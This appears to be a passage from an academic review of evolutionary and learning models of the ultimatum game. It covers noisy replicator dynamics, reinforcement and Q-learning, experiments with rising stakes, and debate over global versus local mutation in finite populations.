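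When both error rates are small, only their ratio affects where the population settles. Halving both rates halves the number of low offers, so selection against rejecters is half as strong. The drift that restores rejecters is also half as strong, so the two forces balance at the same point, though the population takes longer to reach it. Making mistakes rarer therefore does not return the population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

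When error rates depend on the stakes, the required ratio is easy to reach if *α* is small. When nearly all offers are high, responders have almost nothing at stake, so their error rate is close to *β*. If about half of them accept low offers, a proposer still loses about 0.5 units by making a low offer. With *α* = 0.01, responders then make mistakes about fifty times as often as proposers, and the stable share of accepters is about 50.5%.

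### What a successful low offer pays

Drift towards accepting low offers half the time protects high offers only if low offers then earn the proposer less than high offers do. This holds in the mini-ultimatum game, where a low offer accepted half the time earns 1.5 on average. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn 2.5 on average and beat the high offer. Mistakes by responders would then push the population towards low offers, however much noisier responders were than proposers. Gale and colleagues point out that high offers could still survive in this case if mistaken responders usually became rejecters.

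If the total is fixed and the high offer is an equal split, a low offer that is accepted half the time always earns the proposer less on average than a high one, though the difference is tiny when the low offer is close to zero. Repeating the calculation above for other low offers shows that responders must make mistakes about 18 times as often as proposers if the low offer is 10% of the total, but only about 2.6 times as often if it is 40%.

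The size of the low offer has a different effect when nobody makes mistakes. Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente (2024), in *Changing behaviour under unfairness*, studied the replicator dynamics without noise and varied the low offer from zero to half of the sum. The share of starting points that lead to high offers approaches one half at both extremes and is smallest when the low offer is about a quarter of the sum. The standard mini-ultimatum game is therefore close to the case least favourable to high offers. Tiny low offers favour the equal split because, as noted earlier, responders have little incentive to start accepting them. When the low offer is close to half, proposers gain little from making it, so they profit only if almost every responder accepts.

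Arioli and colleagues also tried to turn these results into the probability that an individual responder accepts. Averaging over all starting points gave about a 70% chance of accepting an offer of almost nothing, which would make such an offer the proposer's best choice. They then counted only the starting points that lead to high offers, and chose the shape of the acceptance curve that best fitted experimental data. This implied that proposers should offer at least 34%. That figure is consistent with the experiments, but it is hardly a prediction, because they used the data to derive it.

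The Best Shot game is a better test of the idea that low offers must be unprofitable when responders accept half of them. In this game, two players can contribute to something that benefits both, and a second contribution adds nothing. In a simplified version, if the first mover contributes, she gets 0.4 and the second mover gets 3.7. If she holds back, the second mover can contribute, which reverses those payoffs, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Holding back is therefore like making a very low offer.

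Contributing is better for the first mover only if fewer than about 11% of second movers would contribute after the first mover held back. Drift towards half raises this share far above 11%, so Gale and colleagues predict the unequal outcome in Best Shot even when second movers make many more mistakes than first movers. Prasnikar and Roth had found in experiments that people come close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in Best Shot but not in the ultimatum game. The model explains this difference without assuming that people care about fairness in one game and not in the other. This is not decisive evidence for the model, because the experimental results were already known and Prasnikar and Roth had proposed another explanation, that strategic considerations outweigh fairness in Best Shot.

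### Why the full game needs less noise

In the mini-ultimatum game, responders must be nearly six times as noisy as proposers to sustain high offers, but in the game with 40 units, equal error rates were enough to sustain an offer of 7. The 40-unit game probably needs less noise because a proposer can lower an offer by one unit at a time and gains very little from each reduction.

Only about 3% of responders need to refuse 8 to deter a proposer from cutting an offer of 9 to 8. If mistakes spread minimum acceptable offers evenly from 1 to 9, a ninth of responders would insist on 9. Selection against the more demanding responders reduces that share, but it would have to fall by more than two thirds before the offer of 9 became unstable.

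This also helps to explain why mistakes support small offers more easily than large ones. If responders' minimum acceptable offers are evenly spread, half of those who would accept 2 refuse 1, but only one in twenty of those who would accept 20 refuses 19. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game*, a 2017 working paper by Melt van Schoor, makes the same point, saying that mutation pushes responders toward a higher rate of refusal when the equilibrium offer is lower.

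### Where the population starts and how long it learns

Gale and colleagues ran 1,600 further simulations with stakes-dependent error rates, setting *α* to 1 and *β* to 0.1. They ran one for each combination of a single starting offer and a single starting minimum. If proposers began by offering at least 10, the final offer equalled the responders' starting minimum when that was 10 or less, so responders who began by insisting on 3 ended up with 3. When the starting minimum was above 10, the final offer was nearly always 10.

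The results were similar when proposers began with smaller offers, unless responders started with much higher minimums. In that case, almost nobody earned anything at first, and both populations adjusted. The final offer was lower if responders reduced their minimums quickly, but it was never below the smaller of the starting offer and the starting minimum.

Akdeniz and van Veelen show that the 1995 model can have several stable end states when mutation is rare, and write that this seems to have been overlooked in the 1995 paper. However, that paper's simulations from different starting points already show offers from 1 to 10 surviving under one set of assumptions about noise, at least when error rates depend on the stakes. If responders initially demand a minimum of 1, the offer still ends at 1, so noise does not move a population out of the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Predicting a higher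 offer requires a reason to think responders began by expecting more, such as habits from everyday bargaining.

The simulations also suggest that a short experiment could be misleading about the long-run outcome of learning. When every strategy was equally common at the start, the most common offer was usually 9 by the time players had reconsidered their strategies about 12 to 15 times on average. In some of these populations, offers later fell to 1. This happened with error rates of 1% for proposers and 0.01% for responders, even though offers had seemed to settle at 9.

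Over a still longer period, random shocks can move a population from one stable state to another. Gale and colleagues expect the population to end up at the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but they think this would take too long to matter in existing experiments and that the replicator dynamics are the wrong tool for studying it. Their explanation of high offers therefore applies to a period long enough for learning to settle down but too short for rare shocks to undo the result.

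### How far the result depends on the form of mistakes

The simulations keep producing offers slightly above 20% partly because mistakes were equally likely to lead to any strategy. The final offer falls below 20% if mistaken responders more often adopt very small minimums, and rises if they more often adopt somewhat larger ones. Because of this sensitivity, Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute the result mainly to biased mutation.

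The final offer hardly changed when Gale and colleagues had confused players fall back on an equal split in up to 95% of mistakes, offering 20 as proposers or insisting on 20 as responders. A responder who insists on 20 when the usual offer is 9 gets almost nothing, so selection quickly removes such responders. Mistakes accumulate only among responders whose minimum is at or below the usual offer, because they all earn nearly the same. A habit of insisting on half therefore cannot raise offers from 9 to 20 through mistakes alone.

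Gale and colleagues write that they are "anxious that our results not be remembered for this number". They regard the main result as the survival of offers well above the minimum even when mistakes are very rare. That is a reasonable reading of the simulations, but the model's offers still do not match those in the laboratory, which are typically around 40%. Explaining the laboratory offers also requires habits that people bring with them, and those habits must last through the experiment if learning would otherwise lower offers.

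Uriarte (2003), in *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, criticises the 1995 model for failing to reach the offers seen in experiments and proposes a different source of drift. In this model, some players judge a strategy by how many others in their population use it, not by what it earns. Players loyal to a strategy keep it even if few others use it, while the rest readily give theirs up unless nearly everyone uses it. If the loyal players are those who make high offers and those who reject low ones, the mini-ultimatum game has only one stable outcome, in which all proposers offer half and all responders would reject less. Different patterns of loyalty can make any of the other high-offer equilibria stable.

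This flexibility makes it hard to treat a match with the data as evidence for the model. Uriarte recommends choosing the pattern of loyalty based on laboratory behaviour and a society's values. But if people offer half because they are loyal to offering half, we still need to explain the loyalty. Unlike the 1995 model, this one does show that drift can sustain even the equal split with all low offers rejected.

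### Other ways of learning

High offers can survive under many learning rules besides the replicator dynamics. Gale and colleagues argue that the important condition is that players respond gradually to payoff differences. A strategy that earns slightly more than another should spread slightly faster, and two strategies that earn the same should grow at the same rate. Rejecters then decline slowly when low offers are rare, and mistakes can replace those who are lost.

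The argument fails if players always switch to the exact best reply. Suppose one offer in a million is low. Responders who accept low offers then earn only a millionth of a unit more on average than those who reject them, but every responder who reconsiders still switches to accepting. Selection against rejecters therefore never fades, however small the advantage of accepting. Real people are unlikely to notice such a small difference, so gradual learning is the more plausible assumption.

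People may also learn by trying out different strategies. Lahkar and Mahanta (2025), in *The Best Experienced Payoff Dynamic in the Ultimatum Minigame*, assume that a player who reconsiders tries each strategy a few times against random opponents and adopts whichever earned more on average. In their game, the high offer is half the sum and the low offer is always 1 unit. When players try each strategy only once, the population always ends with low offers that everyone accepts.

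With two tries, low offers again prevail if the sum is 4 or less, even though under the replicator dynamics a third of starting points lead to high offers when the sum is 4. If the sum is more than 4, almost every starting point leads to a stable mixture in which about 53% of proposers make the high offer and 69% of responders accept the low one. This mixture is not a Nash equilibrium, because responders earn more on average by accepting the low offer than by rejecting it.

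Rejecters persist in this mixture because two tries are often misleading. A responder might meet two low offers while trying out accepting low offers, and earn 1 on average. While trying out rejecting them, the same responder might meet one high and one low offer, and earn a quarter of the sum on average. If the sum is more than 4, rejecting looks better. Proposers can be misled too, because one refusal in two tries makes the low offer look worse than the high one.

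Unlike the 1995 model, this one predicts that rejections continue after the population has settled. In the model, about 47% of offers are low and responders reject about 31% of those, so they reject nearly 15% of all offers, close to the 16% that Oosterbeek and colleagues found across many experiments. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the model allows only two offers. If the sum is 10, the low offer is a tenth of it. In the 15 populations that Henrich and colleagues studied in 2006, 56.5% of responders rejected an offer of that size, well above the model's 31%.

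The result also weakens as players gather more experience. If they try each strategy three times, a mixture is stable only if the sum exceeds 6. Only about 21% of proposers in that mixture make the high offer, and the low-offer state is also stable. For any given sum, low offers prevail if players try each strategy often enough, because luck averages out and their choices approach the exact best reply.

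Lahkar and Mahanta take the requirement for a larger sum as evidence that high stakes encourage high offers. But the low offer in their game stays at 1 unit while the sum grows, so it becomes a smaller share. Their result could equally mean that high offers do better when the alternative is more unequal. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, larger sums slightly reduced the share that proposers offered.

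These models all assume that players do not expect to meet the same person again. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses a two-population mini-game in which high offers cannot withstand newcomers who make and accept low offers if each pair plays only once. High offers can withstand these newcomers if the same two players meet repeatedly and respond to each other's last move.

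## Learning from experience within an experiment

Players in a laboratory usually cannot copy whoever is earning the most, but they can repeat what has worked for them. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, asked how much of the behaviour in experiments such learning could explain. They built their model on two long-standing findings from psychology. People and animals tend to repeat actions that have brought rewards, and practice changes behaviour quickly at first and more slowly later.

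### How the model works

In their version of the game, the sum is 10. A proposer chooses an offer from 1 to 9, and a responder chooses a minimum acceptable offer from 1 to 9. Each player has a number for every strategy, called a propensity, and chooses strategies in proportion to these numbers. If *q*ₖ is a player's propensity to use strategy *k*, the probability of using it is

*p*ₖ = *q*ₖ / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ

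A player who uses strategy *k* and earns *x* adds *x* to the propensity *q*ₖ and does not change the others. A payoff of zero changes nothing. The initial propensities add up to 10, so early payoffs have a large effect. A payoff of 5 in the first round makes up a third of the new total, but the same payoff makes up only about 1% when the total is already 500.

Suppose there are only two possible offers, 5 and 1, and responders always accept 5. A proposer starts with equal propensities for the two offers. A responder starts with a propensity of 2 for accepting an offer of 1 and 8 for refusing it. Each plays three rounds, possibly with different partners.

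| | Proposer's propensities (offer 5, offer 1) | Chance of offering 1 | Responder's propensities (accept 1, refuse 1) | Chance of accepting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 5 | 50% | 2, 8 | 20% |
| After round 1 | 5, 5 | 50% | 2, 8 | 20% |
| After round 2 | 10, 5 | 33% | 3, 8 | 27% |
| After round 3 | 15, 5 | 25% | 3, 13 | 19% |

In round 1, the proposer offers 1 to someone who refuses it, and the responder refuses an offer of 1, so both earn nothing. In round 2, the proposer offers 5 and keeps 5, while the responder accepts an offer of 1. In round 3, the proposer offers 5 again. The responder is ready to refuse an offer of 1 but receives 5, and those 5 units are credited to the strategy of refusing 1, even though the responder received no such offer.

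A high offer strengthens whichever strategy the responder is using. On average this leaves the chance of accepting a low offer unchanged, so responders learn to accept low offers only by receiving them, and they learn little from each one. At the start of the example, accepting low offers earns a responder 0.5 units more per round than refusing them, because half of offers are low. If other responders behave like this one, a proposer earns 3.2 units more by offering 5 than by offering 1, which brings in 1.8 on average. Proposers therefore learn faster, and as they stop making low offers, responders have even fewer chances to learn to accept them.

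The outcome would be different if responders were initially more willing to accept low offers. Once more than five ninths of them accept an offer of 1, that offer earns proposers more than an offer of 5, so proposers learn to make it.

### The ultimatum game compared with two others

Roth and Erev compared the model with experiments on three games in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium gives one side almost everything. Players in each experiment kept the same role for ten rounds and met different opponents.

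In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for an object worth the same to each of them, and one seller accepts or rejects the highest bid. Bids varied widely at first, but by round 10 about 40% to 70% of them, depending on the country, were at the highest feasible prices. The model also moves towards the top price, because a buyer who bids less than a rival earns nothing. After 100 rounds, the top price was the most common bid in every simulation.

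The second comparison is the Best Shot game, where the subgame-perfect equilibrium leaves the whole contribution to the second mover. When players in Prasnikar and Roth's experiment knew each other's payoffs, every first mover had learned to contribute nothing before round 10. First movers who knew only their own payoffs moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

In the simulations with full information, the share of first movers who contributed nothing rose from 59% to just under 80% by round 10, and to at least 93% by round 100. Second movers learned slowly, as responders do in the ultimatum game, but contributing earned first movers so little that the second movers' refusals did not deter them from contributing nothing.

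In the ultimatum game, a refused low offer costs the proposer about half the sum. Responders refuse low offers often enough to make them unattractive, so offers change little with experience. Roth and other colleagues had run this game in four countries, and half was the most common offer in all of them in round 1. By round 10, offers differed between countries.

| Country | Refusals of offers near 40%, first two rounds | Most common offer, round 10 | Mean simulated offer, round 10 | Mean simulated offer, round 1,000 |
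|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 of 17 | 40% | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| Japan | 4 of 13 | 40% and 45% | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| United States | 4 of 15 | 50% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| Slovenia | 2 of 12 | 50% | 49.9% | 46.9% |

The simulations used the same learning rule for every country and differed only in their initial propensities, which Roth and Erev estimated from the first two rounds of play. The most common offer had fallen from 50% to 40% by round 4 in the typical Israeli simulation, but was still 50% after 1,000 rounds in the typical Slovenian one. Small initial differences between countries can therefore grow even if people learn in the same way.

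This is good evidence that the model predicts the direction of learning correctly, but weaker evidence that it predicts the speed, since people in the market and Best Shot games learned faster than the simulated players. The ultimatum game is also a less demanding test than it may seem, because the model's starting point comes from the first two of the ten rounds and later offers stay close to it.

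### A passing stage or the end of learning

Roth and Erev think laboratory behaviour belongs to an intermediate stage, when learning has slowed but may not have finished. To show why this matters, they compared three versions of the model. In the first, a strategy disappears for good once its probability falls below 1%. The second gives 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, so players keep experimenting. The third adds forgetting, which reduces all propensities by 0.1% each round so that learning doesn't keep slowing indefinitely.

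They ran each version 100 times from random starting propensities, with one proposer and one responder. After 100,000 rounds of the first version, the most common offer was 4 in 23 runs and 1 in only five. In the version with forgetting, the most common offer was 1 or 2 in 92 runs. Five runs with forgetting continued for a million rounds, and all ended at the subgame-perfect offer of 1.

Over the first hundred rounds, however, the three versions give very similar results, so we cannot tell from a ten-round experiment which of them describes the long run. Roth and Erev add that influences missing from a model matter more once learning has slowed, so its predictions about the distant future are its least reliable.

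In *No Switchbacks*, Carpenter and Matthews (2005) instead propose a model in which rejections continue in the end state. As in Gale and colleagues' imitation model, players compare their payoffs with an aspiration level, but those who fall short must switch to a different strategy rather than copy someone at random.

In the mini-ultimatum game, suppose proposers' aspirations are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and responders' between 0 and 2. A high offer pays 2, so it disappoints a third of the proposers who make it. Let *x* be the share of high offers and *y* the share of responders who accept low ones. Then

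d*x*/d*t* = −*x*/3 + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

d*y*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)(1 − 3*y*/2)

The population stops changing when half of offers are high and two thirds of responders accept low ones, so responders refuse one sixth of all offers. Refusals continue because half of the responders who try accepting a single unit are disappointed, and some of them go back to refusing.

Carpenter and Matthews tested this with 96 students who played the mini-ultimatum game for 20 rounds, and found that their model predicted the changes in play better than the replicator dynamics did. But the model's resting point depends on players' aspirations, and as these rise, it moves towards half of offers being high and half of responders accepting low ones. A good fit therefore depends partly on choosing the right aspirations.

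Proposers may also have much left to learn when they appear to have finished learning. Brenner and Vriend (2003), in *On the Behavior of Proposers in Ultimatum Games*, had 59 people divide 9 units in each of 100 rounds with computerised responders. The proposers knew that no other person would receive the money, so they had no reason to offer more out of fairness to the responder. The responders accepted an offer of 1 unit 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, depending on the group, and an offer of 1 was the most profitable in every group.

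Average offers nevertheless began at about 4 and fell by only 0.004 to 0.012 units per round between rounds 10 and 90. At that rate, they would have needed hundreds more rounds to reach 1. Someone who saw only ten of these rounds could easily have concluded that learning was over. Human responders refuse tiny offers more often, so proposers facing them would have even less reason to try such offers.

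### Learning what each action is worth

Q-learning, a standard method in computer science, works differently from adding up payoffs. An agent estimates the value of each action and moves the estimate part of the way towards each new payoff. If the current estimate is *Q* and the action earns *r*, the new estimate is

*Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

where *α* is between 0 and 1. A refusal now counts against a low offer. With *α* = 0.1, for example, it lowers an estimate of 2 to 1.8, whereas in Roth and Erev's basic model it would leave the propensity unchanged.

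In the mini-ultimatum game, what players learn to do depends on what responders estimate. If responders separately estimate the value of accepting and of refusing a low offer, their estimates approach 1 for accepting and 0 for refusing. With enough experience, responders who usually choose the better action accept nearly every low offer, and proposers learn to make low offers.

If responders instead estimate the value of two general rules, accepting every offer and accepting only high ones, the two estimates are almost equal when low offers are rare. Suppose all agents choose between two actions with odds of *e*^(*d*/*T*) in favor of the one with the higher estimated value, where *d* is the difference between the estimates and *T* measures how random the choices are. With *T* = 0.05 and half of responders refusing low offers, a low offer is worth 1.5 to a proposer and a high one 2, so proposers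 make a low offer only about once in 22,000 games. Responders then choose between the two rules almost at random, and high offers persist.

With *T* = 0.1, this state no longer exists. Proposers make low offers often enough for most responders to learn to accept them, and low offers take over. High offers therefore survive in this model only if responders learn general rules and proposers experiment very little. As in the noisy replicator model, high offers survive because responders have less at stake than proposers.

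### What happens when the stakes rise

If responders' behaviour drives proposers' learning, anything that makes responders more willing to accept should gradually lower offers. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested this in Slovakia with sums worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Each of the 82 proposers and 82 responders played ten rounds with different partners.

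Over all ten rounds, responders refused 26% of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16% at the middle stakes and 14% at the highest. The difference was larger for comparable offers. Slonim and Roth estimated that responders would refuse an offer of 25% about 78% of the time at the lowest stakes but only 33% at the highest. Three responders at the highest stakes still refused offers of 40% of the sum, each worth about 25 hours' wages.

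The first round alone showed no clear effect of stakes. Slonim and Roth calculated that an experiment of this size would detect the difference in rejections less than 5% of the time from first-round data, but at least 90% of the time from all ten rounds. Earlier studies that found no effect may therefore have had too few observations.

Offers also started at similar levels, averaging between 42% and 46% after Slonim and Roth excluded seven proposers with unusual patterns. Among proposers who began by offering at least 35%, offers then fell at the middle and highest stakes but not at the lowest. In simulations with Roth and Erev's model, proposers learned to lower their offers against responders from the two higher-stakes groups and to raise them against responders from the lowest-stakes group, regardless of where the proposers started. Offers changed more slowly in the simulations than in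 the experiment, but this result is still the best support for the model because the experiment was designed to test its prediction.

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, raised the sum in Indonesia to three times the average participant's monthly expenditure. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, while offers hardly changed. That fits the Slovak results, since Cameron's experiment had only two rounds, which left proposers little time to learn.

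The largest stakes come from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues, described in Cooper and Kagel's survey *Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013). The highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest, and the instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers. At the highest stakes, responders rejected only one of 24 offers, although more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20%. Cooper and Kagel point out that so many low offers make the effect of stakes look larger than in other experiments, where most offers are generous enough to be accepted at any stakes. When they limit the Slovak data to offers of 40% or less, the rejection rate falls from 40% at the lowest stakes to 17% at the highest.

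### Do responders learn to accept low offers?

Responders may accept more often when the stakes are high because refusing would cost them too much money, rather than because they have learned. Learning would appear as a change over rounds at the same stakes. Slonim and Roth found no significant trend of this kind in Slovakia at any level of stakes.

One possible reason is that responders had little practice with low offers. More than three quarters of the Slovak offers were at least 40% of the sum, so responders had few chances to learn that accepting a low offer pays more than refusing it. List and Cherry (2000), in *Learning to Accept in Ultimatum Games*, used a design that generates low offers and reported evidence that responders learn to accept them. Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus absolute speed of adjustment in strategic environments*, varied how much experience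 proposers and responders accumulated. They observed responders learning as the models predict, and describe theirs as the first experiment to show this.

Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled data from seven papers in which players changed partners between rounds. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers and more likely to reject low ones. They were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer they received had been larger.

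Lack of practice could explain why responders fail to learn to accept low offers, but not why they reject more of them over time. In Roth and Erev's basic model, the average chance of accepting a low offer cannot fall, and a generous offer in one round does not change, on average, what a responder accepts in the next. Cooper and Dutcher conclude that theories of reciprocity, in which people respond to kind or unkind treatment, fit the data better than models of adaptive learning.

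Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, interprets the pooled results as evidence that people learn a norm. He also cites a repeated experiment by Avrahami and colleagues (2010), in which proposers quickly converged on offering half and responders on demanding it. Responders can evidently learn to accept low offers with enough practice, but they usually don't when proposers are free to choose their offers.

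### What players bring to the first round

In the first round of the Slovak experiment, 49 responders were offered less than half, and eight of them refused. They had not yet seen the result of any game, so learning during the session cannot explain their refusals. The same is true of every rejection in experiments where people play only once.

Roth and Erev's results depend heavily on first-round behaviour, which they do not try to explain. From random starting points, their simulated players could settle on almost any offer, but simulations that began with real players' choices stayed close to an even split for hundreds of rounds. Roth and Erev suggest that people's knowledge and beliefs about the game mainly affect how they first play it, and that they then learn in similar ways.

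Their model can therefore explain why proposers keep making high offers to reluctant responders, but not why the responders were reluctant to begin with. If responders learned this reluctance, they must have done so before the experiment, perhaps through rules that people follow in ordinary life.

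## Chance in finite populations, and a test of explanations from noise

Chance could also have made people reluctant to accept low offers. The replicator dynamics describe populations so large that luck averages out, so a habit that lowers people's payoffs becomes rarer, however slowly. In a group of a hundred, such a habit can spread if a few people who have it happen to have many children or to be copied by others.

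In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues argued that this kind of luck can explain both high offers and punitive rejection. Their model has no reputations and no built-in preference for fairness, and its proposers and responders are equally prone to error. Akdeniz and van Veelen later tested this model, the 1995 model and noise-based explanations in general against the minimum acceptable offers that people state in experiments.

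### A population of a hundred players

In the simulations by Rand and colleagues, each of 100 players has an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1, where 1 is the whole sum. In every generation, each player meets all 99 others and plays twice with each, once in each role. A random player then dies, and the offspring of some player takes the vacant place. A player who earns *π* per meeting on average becomes the parent with a probability proportional to

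exp(*wπ*)

where *w* is the intensity of selection. Suppose one player averages 1 per meeting and another 0.9. The first is 2.7 times as likely to become the parent if *w* is 10, about 11% more likely if *w* is 1, and only 1% more likely if *w* is 0.1.

The newcomer usually inherits both numbers from its parent. With probability *u*, it is a mutant and gets a new offer and a new minimum, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Mutation is therefore global, meaning that the new values can be far from the parent's.

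The process can represent genetic or cultural evolution. Selection is weak if dividing resources has little effect on how many children people have, or if people cannot easily tell who is doing well and so copy others almost at random. In the cultural case, mutants are people who experiment or who misread what someone else is doing.

When selection is strong, average offers and minimums both end up close to zero. As selection weakens, both rise towards one half, and over a wide range the average offer stays above the average minimum. For some combinations of *w* and *u*, the average offer was between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average minimum between 0.2 and 0.35, which Rand and colleagues give as the typical ranges in experiments. Schank and Miller (2026), in another paper called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, put the average offer across experiments at 41.5% and the average minimum at 27.1%,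 both within those ranges. At higher mutation rates, selection must be stronger for the simulated averages to match those from experiments.

### Why players who insist on a third do well

If mutation is rare, a new strategy usually takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. With *u* = 0.001, the population contains about 1.5 strategies on average, compared with 26 when *u* = 0.1. So when mutation is rare, a strategy succeeds if it does well against a single rival.

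Suppose that all players offer exactly the minimum they would accept. When a player whose minimum is *x* meets a rival with a lower minimum, the rival accepts *x*, which leaves the first player with 1 − *x*. The first player rejects the rival's offer, so neither earns anything from it. The first player therefore earns 1 − 2*x* more than the rival, which is an advantage if *x* is below one half. If the rival's minimum is instead some larger amount *z*, the rival rejects *x*, but the first player accepts *z* and leaves the rival with 1 − *z*. The first player's payoff minus the rival's is then 2*z* − 1.

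Averaging over all rivals between 0 and 1 gives the player who insists on *x* an advantage of

*x*(1 − 2*x*) + *x*(1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 3*x*²

which is largest at *x* = 1/3. A higher *x* beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin. Rand and colleagues find the same optimum without assuming that offers equal minimums.

This is the earlier contest between low-accept and high-reject players, with more possible offers. Rejecters again do well partly because high-accept players are usually absent.

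With frequent mutation, a player meets nearly every possible strategy. A random responder accepts an offer of *x* with probability *x*, so a proposer earns *x*(1 − *x*) on average and does best by offering half, while a responder does best by accepting everything. Between these extremes, when selection is very weak and the population size *N* times the mutation rate is greater than 1, the most common strategy has

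offer = (1 + *Nu*)/(4 + 2*Nu*) and minimum = 1/(2 + *Nu*)

With 100 players and *u* = 0.02, that means offering 37.5% and insisting on 25%.

Rand and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that weak selection raises average offers and demands only because random drift carries them towards the middle of the range. They argue that offering and demanding nothing would be the most common strategy if selection still favoured it, but it is not.

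The most common combination of an offer and a minimum need not contain the most common minimum, however. In their calculation for very weak selection, a player with offer *x* and minimum *m* is more common than average to the extent that

*I* + (1 + *Nu*)*x* − (2 + *Nu*)*x*² + *m* − (1 + *Nu*/2)*m*² − 1/2

is above zero, where *I* is 1 if the offer is at least as large as the minimum and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over all offers leaves

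(1 + *Nu*/2)(1/3 − *m*²)

The most common minimum *m* is zero, and higher minimums are steadily rarer. Insisting on a third works well for players who also offer about a third, but badly for those who offer a tenth, because players of their own type refuse their offers. When both groups are counted, a minimum of a third is rarer than a minimum of zero. So the model can favour a fair combination of offer and minimum even though low minimums are the most common, at least when selection is very weak.

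### An experiment on uncertainty

Rand and colleagues drew two predictions from the model. People who learned how to behave where it was hard to see who was successful should both offer and demand more, because selection there was weak. People who learned among others who behaved inconsistently should offer more without demanding more, because mutation there was frequent.

They recruited 140 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to divide 40 cents. All participants stated an offer and the minimum they would accept before learning their role. They also rated how clear it was which people in their daily lives were more or less successful, and how accurate first impressions are.

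Participants who saw success less clearly did offer more (*p* = 0.016) and set higher minimums (*p* = 0.029). Those who had less faith in first impressions also offered more (*p* = 0.031), but their minimums did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.57).

The results fit both predictions but support the model only weakly. A low opinion of first impressions is a very indirect sign that someone grew up among people who changed their behaviour at random. Someone unsure about other people might also offer more as a precaution, which would need no evolutionary explanation. A sample of 140 is too small to show that inconsistency has no effect on minimums.

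### Global and local mutation

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the model's high averages come mainly from how it generates mutants. Under global mutation, a mutant's minimum averages one half whatever its parent's minimum was. Suppose the average minimum is 0.2 and one newcomer in ten is a mutant. Before selection acts, newcomers then average

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23

Mutation therefore keeps raising the minimum, and the average settles where this effect balances selection. If every newcomer is a mutant, the average is one half no matter how strong selection is.

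They made mutation local to remove most of this bias. A mutant's offer or minimum differs from its parent's by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1. A result below 0 becomes 0, and one above 1 becomes 1. For parents between 0.1 and 0.9, a mutant's value is as likely to be lower than its parent's as higher, so a little bias remains only near the ends of the range.

Both averages fell sharply. Raising them to the levels seen in experiments now required weaker selection or more mutation. With *w* at 1 or 10, no amount of mutation was enough, even when every newcomer was a mutant.

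Unequal costs of mistakes still had some effect. When minimums cluster near zero, a proposer gains by offering a little more than the average minimum, since a refusal costs the proposer nearly the whole sum. Responders have less reason to lower their minimums as offers rise above them. The average offer was therefore visibly higher than the average minimum when selection was strong and local mutation was frequent.

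Global mutation produced almost no such gap, because it scatters unusually high minimums so widely that a proposer who raises an offer slightly wins over very few extra responders. Akdeniz and van Veelen take this as a sign that bias, rather than the difference in costs, drives the original results.

They made the same change to the 1995 model by dividing the sum into 50 steps and letting mutants move at most two steps. Offers and minimums were again lower than with global mutation at the same rate. That model needed much higher rates of local mutation to reach the same averages.

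Rand and colleagues also tried a form of local mutation and reported that their results held, because average minimums stayed above zero and average offers stayed above minimums. Akdeniz and van Veelen find the same pattern but at much lower levels, so they disagree with Rand and colleagues mostly about the size of the effect. The local mutation that Rand and colleagues used was also slightly biased. A mutant was most likely to have its parent's value, but the mutants of a parent with a minimum of 0.1 averaged about 0.114.

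Local mutation is the better assumption for genetic evolution. André points out in *Evolutionary parsimony* that evolution builds strategies gradually from adaptive mutations, the vast majority of which have small effects. The better assumption is less clear for cultural change. Someone who confuses the ultimatum game with another kind of bargaining, as in the 1995 model, could jump from demanding almost nothing to demanding half. But there is no particular reason why such jumps should be equally likely to end anywhere between nothing and everything, and the size of the averages depends on assuming that they are.

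### What very weak selection predicts

Even with local mutation, the simulated averages can reach laboratory levels if selection is weak enough, but this is little evidence for the model. When *w* is zero, payoffs have no effect, and values above one half are exactly as likely as values below it, so the long-run averages are one half. When selection is strong, they are close to zero. Almost any average from zero to one half can therefore be matched by choosing an intensity in between, whether or not the model is right.

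Akdeniz and van Veelen looked for predictions that such tuning could not guarantee. In one run, with both *w* and *u* at 0.001 and global mutation, nearly everyone had the same offer and the same minimum at any given moment, but these shared values varied over time across the whole range from 0 to 1. If separate societies resemble separate moments in such a run, almost everyone within a society should agree, while societies should differ greatly. But in Henrich and colleagues' 2006 study of 15 populations, only about a third of the variation in minimums lay between populations.

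More frequent global mutation produced the opposite mismatch. With *u* at 0.1, every population contained nearly all possible minimums in similar numbers, a more even spread than experiments usually find. With local mutation, population averages wandered widely whether mutation was rare or frequent.

Offers and minimums also changed almost independently of each other. The average offer was below the average minimum nearly half the time, although it was slightly higher in the long run. By contrast, in every small-scale society where Henrich and colleagues could calculate the offer that would have earned proposers the most, the average offer was higher than that. This is hard to explain if responders' minimums had almost no influence on offers.

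Selection was much weaker in these runs than in some of the populations that Rand and colleagues describe as fair, where *w* was between about 0.03 and 0.3. The objections therefore apply most strongly when selection is extremely weak, and some of them might not apply when it is moderately weak.

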